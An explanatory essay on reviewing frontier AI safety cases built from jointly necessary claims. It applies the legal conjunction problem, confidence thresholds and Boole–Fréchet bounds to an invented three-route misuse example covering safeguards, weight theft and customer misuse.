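# Judging AI safety cases whose claims must all be true

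## Safety cases and claims that must all be true

A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated setting. The British nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, and other industries followed, including rail, petrochemicals, aerospace and defence (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). Before that, assuring safety mostly meant checking a design against fixed rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules gave developers little reason to assess their systems' safety comprehensively.

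In a safety case, a developer must explain why the test results, design records and procedures together show that the system poses no unacceptable risk. Neither good test results without that explanation nor a checklist of good practice is a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts: objective, argument, evidence and scope. The objective defines "safe enough", which in the paper's example is a chance below one in ten million per year that the system causes an event with 1,000 or more deaths. The argument links the evidence to that objective. The scope sets the conditions under which the argument holds, such as who can access the system and which safeguards are in place. The overall conclusion, for example that deployment poses no unacceptable risk, is called the top-level claim.

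Since 2024, researchers and companies have been trying to apply safety cases to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, but they are still some way from succeeding. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Even in the older industries, Buhl and colleagues find little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners think they do.

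### Who writes it, who reviews it, who decides

The developer writes the safety case, a reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and someone with authority, such as a board of directors or a regulator, decides. In nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, a regulator must approve the case before licensing anyone to build or operate the facility. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar division for AI, with government bodies or accredited third parties validating what developers submit.

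Frontier AI companies mostly decide for themselves whether to deploy a system. In November 2026, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) found that the United Kingdom has no legislative framework for frontier AI safety and lacks powers to halt a deployment. The country's AI Security Institute is not a regulator, and it tests models with the developers' voluntary cooperation. Companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. In the United States, Anthropic has given lawmakers a draft bill that would create a federal power to block certain releases, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*. So the reviewer of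 an AI safety case may be a colleague of the people who wrote it, but faces the same logical problem as a regulator would.

Feakins and colleagues also complain that most AI safety cases come too late. Safety engineers start a safety case at the design stage and maintain it until the system is retired. AI developers tend to write theirs when the model is finished, and argue that the model is safe because tests found nothing bad. Feakins and colleagues point out that an aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test planes not crashing is only one part of the argument for its safety.

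### Claims, arguments and evidence

Several AI safety cases use a notation that the firm Adelard developed and describes in *Claims, Arguments and Evidence (CAE)*. A claim is a statement that an assessor can judge true or false, such as "Unit testing is complete". Evidence is a reference to something that supports the claim, such as a hardware reliability report. A claim may rest directly on evidence or on sub-claims, which rest on further sub-claims or evidence, forming a tree. An argument explains why the evidence or sub-claims support the claim, for instance "because wiring conforms to relevant electrical standards".

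Adelard treats the argument as optional where the intended readers will find the step straightforward. Feakins and colleagues are stricter. They criticize an AI safety case that supports the claim that a model poses no risk of novel cyberattacks with evidence but no argument, which they think misses the point of the notation. They seem to be right about a claim this broad, since hardly anyone would call the step straightforward.

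Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, had already expanded that claim into a hypothetical fragment of a safety case. One branch claims that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the model offline. Three sub-claims support this, about monitoring incidents, revising the safety case and carrying out an emergency protocol. Even if all three are true, the seven-day claim does not follow, because the team might lose a week between one activity and the next. Barrett and colleagues therefore add a side-claim that the team performs the activities in sequence and without delay. The seven-day claim then follows by elementary logic, but it depends on four claims being true rather than the three the diagram first showed.

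Lower down, the evidence for the emergency protocol is a successful test, which supports it only if the test resembled real conditions. Barrett and colleagues then add evidence that staff would not follow the protocol under pressure. A defeater is a specific reason, like this one, to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it.

A reviewer therefore has to check both whether the sub-claims, if all true, would establish the claim above them, and whether the evidence gives enough reason to believe each sub-claim. A case's logic can be flawless even when the evidence for its sub-claims is too weak to justify believing them.

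### When every claim is needed and when one is enough

Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, wrote out a case for an imaginary AI assistant. Its top-level claim is that the assistant does not raise a certain class of risk above a set threshold. Directly beneath it stand three claims:

- C1: the assistant can add to that class of risk only by helping novices along one particular pathway to harm.
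- C2: if the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its own procedures, risk along that pathway stays below the threshold.
- C3: the safeguards do stay in place and keep working for as long as the deployment lasts.

These claims are jointly necessary, meaning that all of them must be true for the top-level claim to hold. None can substitute for another. If a developer's red team, people whose job is to defeat the safeguards, spends months trying to get harmful answers out of the assistant and fails, that is good evidence for C2. It is not evidence for C1, because the red team attacked only the pathway it knew about. C2 is also conditional, so it is worth little unless C3 is true. Strictly speaking, a false C1 need not make the top-level claim false, because the overlooked pathway might carry very little risk. But it leaves the developer with no argument for the top-level claim,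 so a reviewer judging the case as written has to treat C1 as necessary.

When claims are alternatives, only one of them needs to be true. For example, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes two alternative safety cases against misuse. A developer can argue that the model lacks the capability to help with serious harm, or that mitigations keep people from accessing such a capability if the model has it. Clymer and colleagues begin with a model whose dangerous capability the developer has already confirmed, so they cannot argue that the model lacks it. This does not weaken their safety case, provided the argument from safeguards succeeds.

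Suppose tests show that a model can help with an attack, but its safeguards do stop anyone from getting that help. The inability claim is false and the mitigation claim is true. A reviewer who knows that only one of these claims has to be true accepts the case. A reviewer who thinks both must be true rejects a model that meets its objective. Now suppose that C2 is true and C1 is false in the case from Clymer and colleagues, where both claims must be true. A reviewer who mistakes them for alternatives approves an assistant with an open, untested pathway. Each case has one true claim and one false one, but the first should be accepted and the second rejected. Reviewers cannot tell this from the wording of the claims, or from a diagram, where both cases look like two boxes under a third. They need the argument that connects the claims, so they should insist that developers write it down.

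Real cases mix the two structures. The mitigation claim may be an alternative to the inability claim, but a developer still needs something like C1, C2 and C3 together to establish it.

### Confidence in a claim and the rate inside it

A reviewer might report being 90% sure that fewer than 1 in 1,000 attempts to get past the safeguards succeed. The 1 in 1,000 is a failure rate, and it is part of the claim about how the safeguards perform. The 90% is the reviewer's confidence, the probability they assign to that claim being true. Confidence and the true failure rate can change independently. Further testing may raise the reviewer's confidence while the safeguards stay the same, and a new safeguard may lower the true failure rate without making the reviewer any surer if they have not seen it tested. The remaining 10% is the probability that the true failure rate is 1 in 1,000 or higher. It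 does not indicate how much higher, and it does not mean that one attempt in ten succeeds.

Barrett and colleagues give the analogy of a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose past forecasts of sun have been right 95% of the time. The 95% describes the reliability of the forecasting, and would still do so if the forecast were itself a probability.

A developer can trade the strength of a safety claim against confidence in it. It can claim that a model poses no cyber risk at all, but it will then struggle to make anyone confident of that. Or it can claim only that the chance of damage above a given amount is no more than a given percentage, which is easier to believe. A confidence figure therefore means little to someone who hasn't read the claim it applies to.

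People disagree about how seriously to take such figures. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, 13 of whom viewed quantitative methods for assessing confidence negatively and one positively. Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who devised the method that Barrett and colleagues apply, think the absolute values it gives for higher-level claims have little significance, and recommend using them to compare one version of an argument with another. With numbers, a reader can still see exactly what a rule for accepting safety cases would do, whether or not a reviewer could defend their precise values.

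### Burden, standard and the two errors

In law, the burden of proof determines who must prove a claim. The prosecution carries it in a criminal trial, and the claimant usually does in a civil suit. If the evidence leaves the matter undecided, the party with the burden loses. Safety cases put the burden on the developer. Buhl and colleagues describe the convention as assuming that a system is unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe, so a reviewer who cannot tell either way should refuse approval.

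The standard of proof sets how strongly a party must prove a fact. Civil courts generally ask whether the fact is more likely than not, while criminal courts ask for proof beyond reasonable doubt. Frontier AI has no agreed equivalent. Barrett and colleagues note that published engineering standards for car electronics and aircraft software define how much assurance work a given level of risk requires, whereas developers of frontier models have to work out for themselves how much is enough.

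A standard of proof is also different from a risk threshold. In the example from Buhl and colleagues, the threshold is a limit of one in ten million per year, and the developer must show that the system stays under it. The standard of proof is how sure the reviewer must be that it does. A regulator needs to set both. The United Kingdom has not yet set risk thresholds, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee lists the lack of these and of definitions of acceptable harm among the gaps in the country's safeguards.

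Under any standard, however strict, a reviewer can make a false approval, which is accepting a safety case when a necessary claim is false, or a false refusal, which is rejecting one when all its necessary claims are true. Whether a decision is an error depends on the truth of the claims, which the reviewer does not know at the time, and not on the quality of the reasoning or what happens afterwards. If a company releases a model because of a false claim and no harm follows for years, the approval was still false. A careful reviewer with poor evidence may be right to refuse and still make a false refusal.

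### The three-route example

In this invented example, a developer wants to release a model capable of serious help with cyberattacks. The top-level claim of its safety case is that no one outside the company can get such help from the model. Outsiders might try three routes, and the developer makes one claim about each. The reviewer has studied the evidence and assigned each claim the confidence shown.

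| Claim | What must be true | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A | The public service's safeguards hold | 0.85 |
| B | Nobody steals the model's weights | 0.90 |
| C | Customers with less restricted access do not misuse it | 0.80 |

The weights are the trained model's numerical parameters, and a thief who had them could run the model without the developer's safeguards. Claim C concerns customers such as security firms, which need the model to discuss attacks that the public version won't. Restricting a dangerous capability to vetted users is one of the mitigations in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, and it works only as well as the vetting.

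The three figures are the reviewer's confidence in each claim. The 0.85 for claim A is the probability that the safeguards hold, not the share of attacks they stop. All three claims must be true for the safety case to hold, because outsiders need only one open route to get the help. The example assumes that no fourth route exists, but a real developer would have to argue for this, as Clymer and colleagues do with C1. The example doesn't specify whether the three claims would tend to fail together.

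Each claim is considerably more likely to be true than false. But the top-level claim requires all of them to be true, and several claims can each pass a threshold while the probability that all of them are true falls below it. Evidence lawyers call this the conjunction problem. To decide whether to accept the case, the reviewer could require a minimum confidence in each claim, or in all three together, or could compare the developer's account of the evidence with rival accounts in which one of the routes is open. These methods may give different answers about A, B and C, so the reviewer has to know which one to trust and who is harmed when it gives the wrong answer.

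## The conjunction problem and its premises

In an American negligence suit, the plaintiff may have to prove that the defendant breached a duty of care, that the breach caused her harm, and that she suffered damages. Lawyers call these the elements of her claim. Evidence theorists usually write the civil standard of proof as a probability above 0.5. Suppose the jury gives each element a probability of 0.6. If the elements are independent, meaning that the truth of one doesn't change the probability of the others, the probability that all three are true is 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216. *The Conjunction Problem and the Logic of Jury Findings* (Schwartz and Sober, 2017) explains that a jury that checks the elements one at a time will find for the plaintiff even though her claim is probably false, while a jury that considers the claim as a whole will find against her even though she has proved every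 element.

The same thing happens in the three-route example. Suppose a regulator requires a confidence of at least 0.75 in each claim. Claims A, B and C all pass. If they are independent, the probability that all three are true is 0.85 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.612, which leaves a 0.388 probability that at least one route is open. The regulator would therefore approve the model if the 0.75 threshold applied to each claim, but refuse it on the same evidence if the threshold applied to the whole case. Dependence between the claims would change the 0.612, but could not raise it above 0.80, the confidence in the weakest claim.

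### Tribe and Cohen

Laurence Tribe seems to have been the first to describe the problem, in his 1971 paper *Trial by Mathematics*, which argued more generally against mathematical methods in court. He thought their advocates had greatly exaggerated their usefulness, and that even if the methods made trials more accurate, they would conflict too much with other values for courts to use them widely.

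The debate grew after the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published *The Probable and the Provable* in 1977. Cohen believed that ordinary probability theory is about how often recurring events happen, whereas a court has to reconstruct a single event. He also thought it unfair to make a plaintiff prove the whole claim as well as every element. He took the conjunction problem as evidence that legal proof needs a different kind of probability, and devised one he called Baconian.

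Allen and Lively (2004), in *Burdens of Persuasion in Civil Cases*, think this effort failed because errors about separate elements accumulate in Cohen's system just as they do in the ordinary one. If one false element is enough to make a verdict wrong, each additional element is another way for it to be wrong, however the jury represents its doubts. Anyone who hopes to escape the problem by changing the mathematics has to answer this objection.

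### Five assumptions

Schwartz and Sober trace the conflict to five assumptions about how courts decide claims:

1. The elements of a claim form a conjunction, so the claim is true only if they all are.
2. The jury gives each element a probability between zero and one.
3. The probability of the claim is the product of the probabilities of its elements, and so is never higher than the lowest of them.
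4. For the claimant to win, it is necessary and sufficient that the probability of each element exceeds the threshold.
5. The claimant wins if the probability of the whole claim exceeds the threshold, and otherwise loses.

The first three assumptions apply probability theory to a legal claim. Assumptions 4 and 5 are rules for reaching a verdict, and a legal system can choose whether to adopt them.

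Schwartz and Sober then split assumption 4 in two. Under 4a, a claimant must prove every element to win. Under 4b, proving every element is enough to win. 4a follows from assumptions 3 and 5. If one element has a probability of 0.4, for example, the probability of the whole claim cannot exceed 0.4. 4b doesn't follow from the other assumptions. It contradicts assumption 5 whenever every element passes but the product of their probabilities does not, and dropping it removes the contradiction.

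A regulator in the three-route example could have two rules, "approve if every claim reaches 0.75" and "refuse if the whole case is below 0.75". A reviewer could not follow both, because the first requires approval and the second requires refusal. If the first rule were instead "refuse if any claim is below 0.75", the reviewer could follow both by refusing the case, since the case as a whole is below 0.75 even though no single claim is.

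This removes the contradiction, but the developer's case still fails even though each of its three claims looked good enough. Schwartz and Sober call the difference between passing every element and passing overall the "probability gap", and they regard the feeling that it is unfair to claimants as a mathematical mistake. That seems a little too quick, because arithmetic can show what a threshold of 0.75 for the whole case requires of each claim, but not that 0.75 is the right threshold. A regulator who finds the requirements excessive can openly lower the threshold, but can't reasonably keep it and ignore the result of multiplying the probabilities.

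Other theorists have kept 4b and given up something else. Cohen replaced the ordinary rules of probability. The legal scholar Charles Nesson gave up assumption 5 and argued that courts do, and should, judge the elements separately. Supporters of relative plausibility change assumption 5 so that the claimant's explanation has to be more plausible than the defendant's, instead of reaching a fixed probability.

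### What juries are told

The proposal to drop 4b comes from Dale Nance's *A Comment on the Supposed Paradoxes of a Mathematical Interpretation* (1986). Nance took no side on whether courts should quantify their decisions, and wanted only to point out a weakness in how participants in that debate read the law. He cited a model instruction for federal juries, which requires the plaintiff to prove "every essential element of his claim" and tells the jury to find for the defendant if the proof fails on any element. "Every" can mean each element separately or all of them together. Nance suggested that the sentence about failure may simply remind jurors that they can stop deliberating once an element fails.

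Schwartz and Sober develop this into what they call an entailment check. A story cannot be more probable than any fact it entails. For example, "He arrived at the airport on time" cannot be more probable than "he arrived at the airport". So a juror who finds one element improbable can reject the claim without multiplying probabilities. If no element is improbable, the juror still has to ask whether the whole claim is probable.

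Allen and Lively reply that the law is much clearer than Nance allows. In their view, the phrase "any essential element" shows that jurors must consider the elements one at a time. The same book of model instructions lists six elements of fraud and directs the jury to find for the plaintiff if the plaintiff has established each of them. They also cite an unbroken line of Florida cases, California's evidence rules and case law, and instructions from Illinois and Massachusetts. The only state they could not classify was New Hampshire, whose courts seem to treat "all" and "each" as synonyms.

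Much of this evidence doesn't count against Nance, who agrees that a plaintiff must prove each element. When a Massachusetts judge tells jurors that the plaintiff has the burden of proving each essential element, they learn that she loses if she fails to prove one, but not that she wins if she proves them all. The Florida cases have the same limitation. The fraud and Illinois instructions are better evidence, because under them the jury must find for the plaintiff once she has proved each element.

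Schwartz and Sober then surveyed model instructions from 55 American jurisdictions. They found the conjunction problem in 11 of 47 civil sets and 15 of 45 criminal sets. Illinois is on the civil list, and in Virginia jurors "shall" convict if the prosecution has proved each element beyond a reasonable doubt. So Nance's reading is possible in most places but wrong in a sizeable minority. The exact count depends on how Schwartz and Sober interpreted the wording, since they generally took "each" and "every" to mean separately and "all" to mean together.

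In some civil trials, the judge gives the jury a special verdict form, a list of yes-or-no questions that usually follows the elements. Jurors who answer yes to every question about liability have no straightforward way to find for the defendant, even if they doubt the claim as a whole. A review template for safety cases would have the same defect if it had one box per claim and none for the whole case. Regulators, however, can write new rules that state whether passing every claim is enough.

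### How much confidence each claim needs

If a case has *n* independent claims, all held with equal confidence, and confidence in the whole case must reach a threshold *t*, then each claim needs confidence of at least the *n*th root of *t*. The table shows this minimum for three thresholds.

| Number of independent claims | Each claim needs, for 0.50 overall | For 0.75 overall | For 0.95 overall |
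|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.950 |
| 2 | 0.707 | 0.866 | 0.975 |
| 3 | 0.794 | 0.909 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.841 | 0.931 | 0.987 |
| 10 | 0.933 | 0.972 | 0.995 |

A plaintiff who must prove four independent elements needs a probability of about 0.84 on each to reach an even chance overall, and Schwartz and Sober think this figure strikes people as unfair. At higher thresholds, it helps to think about doubt instead of confidence. A regulator who wants 0.95 overall can tolerate a total doubt of 0.05, which allows about 0.017 per claim if there are three claims and about 0.005 if there are ten. If ten independent claims each have a probability of 0.95, the probability that all of them are true is only about 0.60.

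The claims don't need equal confidence, because strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another. In the three-route example, if A stays at 0.85 and B at 0.90, the developer could reach 0.75 overall by raising C to about 0.98. But no improvement to C could bring the case to 0.95, because A and B are each below 0.95.

### Attempts to avoid multiplying

In *Death of paradox* (2013), Clermont proposed replacing multiplication with the minimum rule from fuzzy logic, in which statements can be partly true. Under this rule, a conjunction is as true as its least true part. If fault is 0.60 true and causation is 0.60 true, then both together are 0.60 true, so a plaintiff who has proved every element has also proved her claim. Elsewhere, Clermont puts the principle in terms of belief, saying that someone who believes each of two facts, because each passes the threshold for belief, believes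 both together.

When juries decide each element of a claim separately, a plaintiff can win on a lower joint probability if lawmakers have divided the claim into more elements. Clermont finds it baffling that so much should depend on where lawyers drew the lines long ago. The minimum rule is attractive because, he says, it makes no difference under that rule how many elements there are or where the lines fall.

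Schwartz and Sober object that Clermont gets his results by rounding up. In one of his examples, there is a 60% chance that Tom is the perpetrator, and the perpetrator is 70% at fault. Clermont concludes that there is a 60% chance that Tom is legally at fault, because he treats 70% fault as enough for liability and therefore as settled. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer once fault is settled, since 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Schwartz and Sober find this rounding in all of Clermont's examples and in Nesson, who wanted jurors to treat an element as established once they think it probable and to repress any remaining doubts.

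In the three-route example, the minimum rule gives 0.80, so the case passes a threshold of 0.75. If the claims are independent, a reviewer can reach 0.80 only by treating A and B as certain, which means ignoring a 0.15 doubt about the safeguards and a 0.10 doubt about theft without any justification in the evidence.

The rule does worse with more claims. Suppose a safety case has ten independent claims, each with a probability of 0.80. The minimum is still 0.80, but the probability that they are all true is about 0.11. If a regulator approved a hundred such cases and the reviewers' confidence was accurate, only about 11 would have no false claims. The number of claims ought to matter in a safety case, because each one is another way for the case to fail, yet Clermont counts it as an advantage that the number of elements stops mattering. Fuzzy logic may still be useful for vague claims, since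 whether a customer's behaviour counts as misuse, for example, can be a matter of degree. A claim that no thief has copied the weights isn't vague in this way.

Levmore (2001), in *Conjunction and Aggregation*, proposes another solution, which Allen and Lively examine at length. He accepts multiplying the probabilities but thinks the ones being multiplied are too low. His argument uses a theorem by the eighteenth-century mathematician Condorcet. If each member of a group is more likely than not to choose correctly between two options, the majority is more likely to be right in a larger group. So if every juror separately puts negligence at 0.6, their agreement may justify a figure much higher than 0.6, which would raise the product.

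Allen and Lively reply that the version of the theorem Levmore uses requires voters not to influence one another, and jurors deliberate together. Members of a safety review panel usually would too. They would also read the same evidence, supplied by the same developer, so if it misled one member it would probably mislead the rest. Their agreement would therefore be weak evidence that they hadn't all missed the same flaw.

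### How people actually combine claims

*Paradoxes and Probabilities* (Irvine, 2024), a doctoral dissertation at the University of Chicago, reports four online experiments on how people without legal training decide cases with several elements. In each, a man buys a house, discovers a plumbing problem that the seller knew about, and sues for fraud.

In the first experiment, 766 participants read either a strong or a weak version of the buyer's case and judged either two or four elements. When the evidence was strong, 94% found for the buyer, compared with 55% when it was weak. The number of elements made almost no difference, with 75% finding for the buyer on two elements and 74% on four. Clermont quotes a claim that anyone who has litigated a real case knows that plaintiffs do worse when more elements are in dispute. If that is true, Irvine's participants did not behave like real juries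 in this respect.

The second experiment tested whether the buyer's chance of winning changes when the instructions require a verdict for him once he has proved all the elements. He won 57% of the time with that requirement and 54% without it. With only 93 participants, the experiment was too small to show that the requirement makes no difference.

In the third experiment, Irvine gave 251 people twelve versions of the dispute and told them the probability of each of two elements and that the elements were independent. She then identified the method that came closest to each person's answers. About 55% averaged the two probabilities, and only 8% multiplied them. Explaining probability beforehand helped slightly, with 12% multiplying, compared with 4% of those who got the explanation afterwards. In four of the twelve versions, both probabilities were above 0.5 but their product was not. In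 those four, 68% of participants always found for the buyer and 9% always found against him.

The fourth experiment, with 399 people, replaced the numbers with phrases such as "somewhat likely". Among the 124 who had to turn these phrases into numbers for each case, 60% averaged and 5% multiplied.

The participants each decided simplified disputes on a screen, without deliberation, and a professional safety reviewer might do better. Legal education may not be enough to prevent the error, though. Irvine describes a 1978 experiment by Goldsmith in which Norwegian law students also gave conjunctions higher probabilities than their own estimates of the parts implied.

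The results complicate Schwartz and Sober's suggestion that jurors will naturally judge the whole claim unless someone instructs them otherwise. In the third experiment, participants' verdicts matched their own figure for the whole case in 11.2 of 12 versions on average, but most participants had found that figure by averaging the probabilities of the parts. Someone who averages 0.6 and 0.7 gets 0.65 and finds for the buyer, just as they would if 4b were the rule, although the product is 0.42. So telling people to consider the whole case may achieve little if they don't know how to combine its parts.

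Averaging would be a particular problem in safety cases because a developer could make a case look better by adding claims that nobody doubts. In the three-route example, the average is 0.85. If the developer added a fourth necessary claim, independent of the others and given a probability of 0.95, the average would rise to 0.875, while the probability that all the claims are true would fall from 0.612 to 0.581. Averaging can also hide a doubtful claim among likely ones, since 0.95, 0.95 and 0.40 average about 0.77. Requiring a minimum probability for each claim would catch this, which is a good reason to keep 4a even when the decision depends on the whole case.

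### From trials to safety cases

The legal scholars were writing about courts, so any lesson for AI safety cases is inferred from their arguments. A trial reconstructs a past event, while a safety case also makes predictions. Claims A and C are predictions about how safeguards and customers will behave. Maths on Trial's *Tribe's reaction to probability at trial* (2012) quotes Tribe's distinction between using mathematics to decide "what occurred on a particular, unique occasion" and using it where the law's task is to measure the likely effects of a process. Cohen's complaint was also about unique past events, and Clermont argues that ordinary probability suits predictions better than reconstructions. The main objections to multiplying probabilities in court are therefore weaker for safety cases, and the conjunction problem is harder to dismiss.

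The contrast is only partial. Some claims in a safety case are about the past or present, for example that nobody has copied the weights, or that the developer tested the same model it plans to release. A new model also has no long record of similar deployments from which a reviewer could count frequencies, so the reviewer's confidence is a judgement, much like a juror's. Multiplication still applies, because it works for degrees of belief as well as for frequencies, provided the person holding those beliefs wants them to be consistent.

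Predictions also cover a period of time. Suppose the 0.90 for claim B, that nobody steals the weights, covers one year. If the risk is the same each year and the years are independent, the confidence that nobody steals them in three years is 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.729, which is below the 0.75 threshold. The three-year claim is a conjunction of three one-year claims, and a reviewer cannot assess claim B without knowing the period it covers.

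Court cases and safety cases also differ in who divides the claim. In court, statutes and precedents fix the elements before the dispute begins, and the plaintiff can't rearrange them. In a safety case, the developer chooses the claims. If the regulator only checks whether each claim reaches 0.75, the developer has a reason to divide them finely. The claim that no outsider can get serious help from the model fails as a whole, with a confidence of 0.612, but passes when divided into A, B and C. Similarly, if claim C had a confidence of only 0.70, the developer could replace it with two claims, that the vetting admits only honest customers and that nobody takes over an honest customer's account. If these were independent and each had a confidence of 0.84, both would pass, even though their joint probability would still be about 0.70.

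The legal scholar Richard Friedman observed that dividing a claim into more elements doesn't alter its substance, so the probability of the whole stays the same. A developer therefore gains nothing by splitting claims if the threshold applies to the whole case. Under the minimum rule, splitting can help the developer if the reviewer's figures are probabilities, because replacing a claim at 0.70 with two at 0.84 raises the minimum. Clermont might answer that the reviewer should have used the minimum rule inside claim C as well. The reviewer would then have to apply it down to the smallest facts, and the resulting figures would no longer be probabilities that the claims are true.

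An author can also omit a necessary claim, and a reviewer who multiplies only the confidence levels of the stated claims treats the missing one as certain. If the reviewer in the three-route example were only 0.90 confident that no fourth route exists, independently of the other claims, confidence in the whole case would fall from 0.612 to about 0.551. A developer who admits that there might be a fourth route would look worse than one who never mentions it, unless the reviewer adds the missing claim to both cases.

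## When the claims depend on one another

Multiplying 0.85, 0.90 and 0.80 gives the right answer for the three-route example only if the claims are independent. The general rule for two claims is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

where P(B given A) is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. For three claims, the reviewer multiplies P(A), P(B given A) and P(C given A and B). If the claims are independent, the suppositions change nothing and the rule reduces to multiplying the three confidences.

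Suppose the reviewer thinks a company whose safeguards hold is probably competent at security in general. The reviewer might then put B at 0.95 instead of 0.90 if A is true, and C at 0.88 instead of 0.80 if A and B are both true. The probability that all three are true is now 0.85 × 0.95 × 0.88, or about 0.711, although the reviewer's confidence in each claim taken separately has not changed.

### Elements that share facts

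Schwartz and Sober think evidence scholars have made the conjunction problem look worse than it is by treating the elements of a legal claim as probabilistically independent. Some scholars knew this was wrong but assumed it to keep the arithmetic simple. Others may have confused probabilistic independence with logical independence, which only requires that every combination of true and false be possible. "It is raining" and "you are carrying an umbrella" are logically independent, but if you follow accurate forecasts, each makes the other more probable.

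Sometimes one element of a legal claim can't be true unless another is. A defendant cannot breach a duty of care without having one, so the probability of a duty given a breach is 1. If a juror gives the breach a probability of 0.6 and the duty 0.7, the probability of both is 0.6. Multiplying the two numbers to get 0.42 counts the doubt about the duty twice. A reviewer of a safety case could make the same mistake by multiplying the probability that the safeguards work at launch by the probability that they work from launch until the end of the year.

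Other elements are evidence for one another. In an armed robbery, evidence of the threat also tends to be evidence of the weapon. Schwartz and Sober calculate that if fault has a probability of 0.95 given causation, causation needs a probability of only about 0.526 for the probability of both to exceed 0.5. They claim that this narrows the probability gap considerably, but not that it closes it. They also allow for exceptions, such as the crime of possessing a gun as a convicted felon, where the possession and the earlier conviction seem to be independent.

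This argument is weaker for safety cases. A plaintiff tells one story, in which each fact tends to make the next more believable, while claims A, B and C are about separate routes. Some of the dependence may even be negative. If the public safeguards hold, attackers have more reason to steal the weights or pose as honest customers, so A being true could make B and C less likely. A developer with a fixed security budget might also protect one route at the expense of another. The joint probability could then be below 0.612.

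### Limits that hold under any dependence

A reviewer who doesn't know how the claims depend on one another can still set limits on the probability that all of them are true. It is at most the lowest confidence in any one claim, and at least 1 minus the sum of the doubts, or zero if the doubts add up to more than 1. In the three-route example the doubts are 0.15, 0.10 and 0.20, so the probability is between 0.55 and 0.80.

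The probability that all the claims are true is 0.80 if A and B are false only when C is false too, because A and B then add no further risk. It is 0.55 if no two claims are ever false together, because their probabilities of being false then add up. Mathematicians call these limits Boole–Fréchet bounds. *Constructive Proofs of Generalized Boole–Fréchet Bounds* (2025) describes the probability distributions that reach them, so nobody can tighten them without learning something about how the claims depend on one another.

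Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) point out in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* that the lower bound applies to correlated claims as well as independent ones. Barrett and colleagues mistakenly state that it assumes independence.

The bounds alone can settle some decisions. However the claims depend on one another, the three-route example passes if the whole-case threshold is 0.50 and fails if it is 0.85. At 0.75, the result depends on how far the doubts overlap. Since the developer has the burden of proof, it should have to show that the doubts overlap enough.

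When each claim is very likely to be true, independence gives a joint probability close to the lowest possible. Three claims at 0.99 have a joint probability of about 0.9703 if they are independent, and of at least 0.97 however they depend on one another. A reviewer who wrongly assumes independence here can overstate the joint probability by at most about 0.0003.

### One testing method behind three claims

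Suppose a developer uses the same testing method to support three necessary claims. The reviewer thinks there is a 0.9 probability that the method is sound. If it is sound, each claim has a 0.95 probability of being true. If it is unsound, each claim has a probability of only 0.4. An unsound method takes away most of the reason for believing that the safeguards work, though it doesn't make them fail. Once the reviewer knows whether the method is sound, the claims are independent.

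Each claim then has a probability of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.895. The probability that all three are true is 0.9 × 0.95³ + 0.1 × 0.4³, or about 0.778. The table compares this with the probability for three independent claims that each have a probability of 0.895.

| Outcome | Independent claims | Shared testing method |
|---|---|---|
| A given claim is true | 0.895 | 0.895 |
| All three are true | 0.717 | 0.778 |
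| At least one is false | 0.283 | 0.222 |
| All three are false | 0.0012 | 0.0217 |

With a whole-case threshold of 0.75, the shared method turns a refusal into an approval.

If the reviewer's probabilities are accurate, 1,000 such cases would contain about 315 false claims with or without the shared method. Those false claims would fall in about 283 cases if the claims were independent, but in only about 222 with the shared method. One false claim is enough to make a case fail, so fewer cases fail when false claims occur together.

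The reviewer still has reason to worry about the method, because if it turned out to be unsound, the probability that all three claims are true would fall from 0.778 to 0.064. Strigini (2025) gives a similar example in a workshop talk on safety. If 90% of newly certified airliner models have an accident probability of at most one in ten million per flight, but the other 10% have one in a hundred, a passenger on a new model faces a risk of about one in a thousand. Almost all of that risk comes from the bad 10%, so making the other models even safer would barely reduce it.

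### Why the same dependence hurts layered protection

If the three claims are instead alternatives, each about a safeguard that would be enough by itself, the protection fails only when all three are false. The probability of that is 0.0217 with the shared testing method and 0.0012 under independence. The shared method therefore makes failure about 19 times as likely, with about 22 failures in the 1,000 imagined cases instead of one.

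In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) imagine ten safety techniques, each with a 0.1 probability of failing. If the failures are independent, the probability that all ten fail is one in ten billion. If the techniques always fail together, it is 0.1, which is ten times the risk of relying on a single technique with a 0.01 probability of failing.

Engineers have the same difficulty when they offer two lines of argument for one claim. In Bloomfield and Littlewood (2004), *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims*, each line rests on an assumption that has a 10% chance of being false. Even if the assumption is true, the evidence leaves a 10% doubt, so one line alone gives 81% confidence. A second line raises this to 89.1% if there is a 1% chance that both assumptions are false, and to 85.5% if that chance is 5%. If it is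 10%, the assumptions are always false together and the second line adds nothing.

Bloomfield and Littlewood expect some positive dependence, because finding one assumption false suggests that the engineers have a poor understanding of the system in general. They also consider designing the second argument to avoid the known weaknesses of the first, which could make both less likely to be wrong together than if they were independent. They say that engineers who claim to have achieved this with the systems themselves usually meet justified suspicion, although it may be easier to do with arguments.

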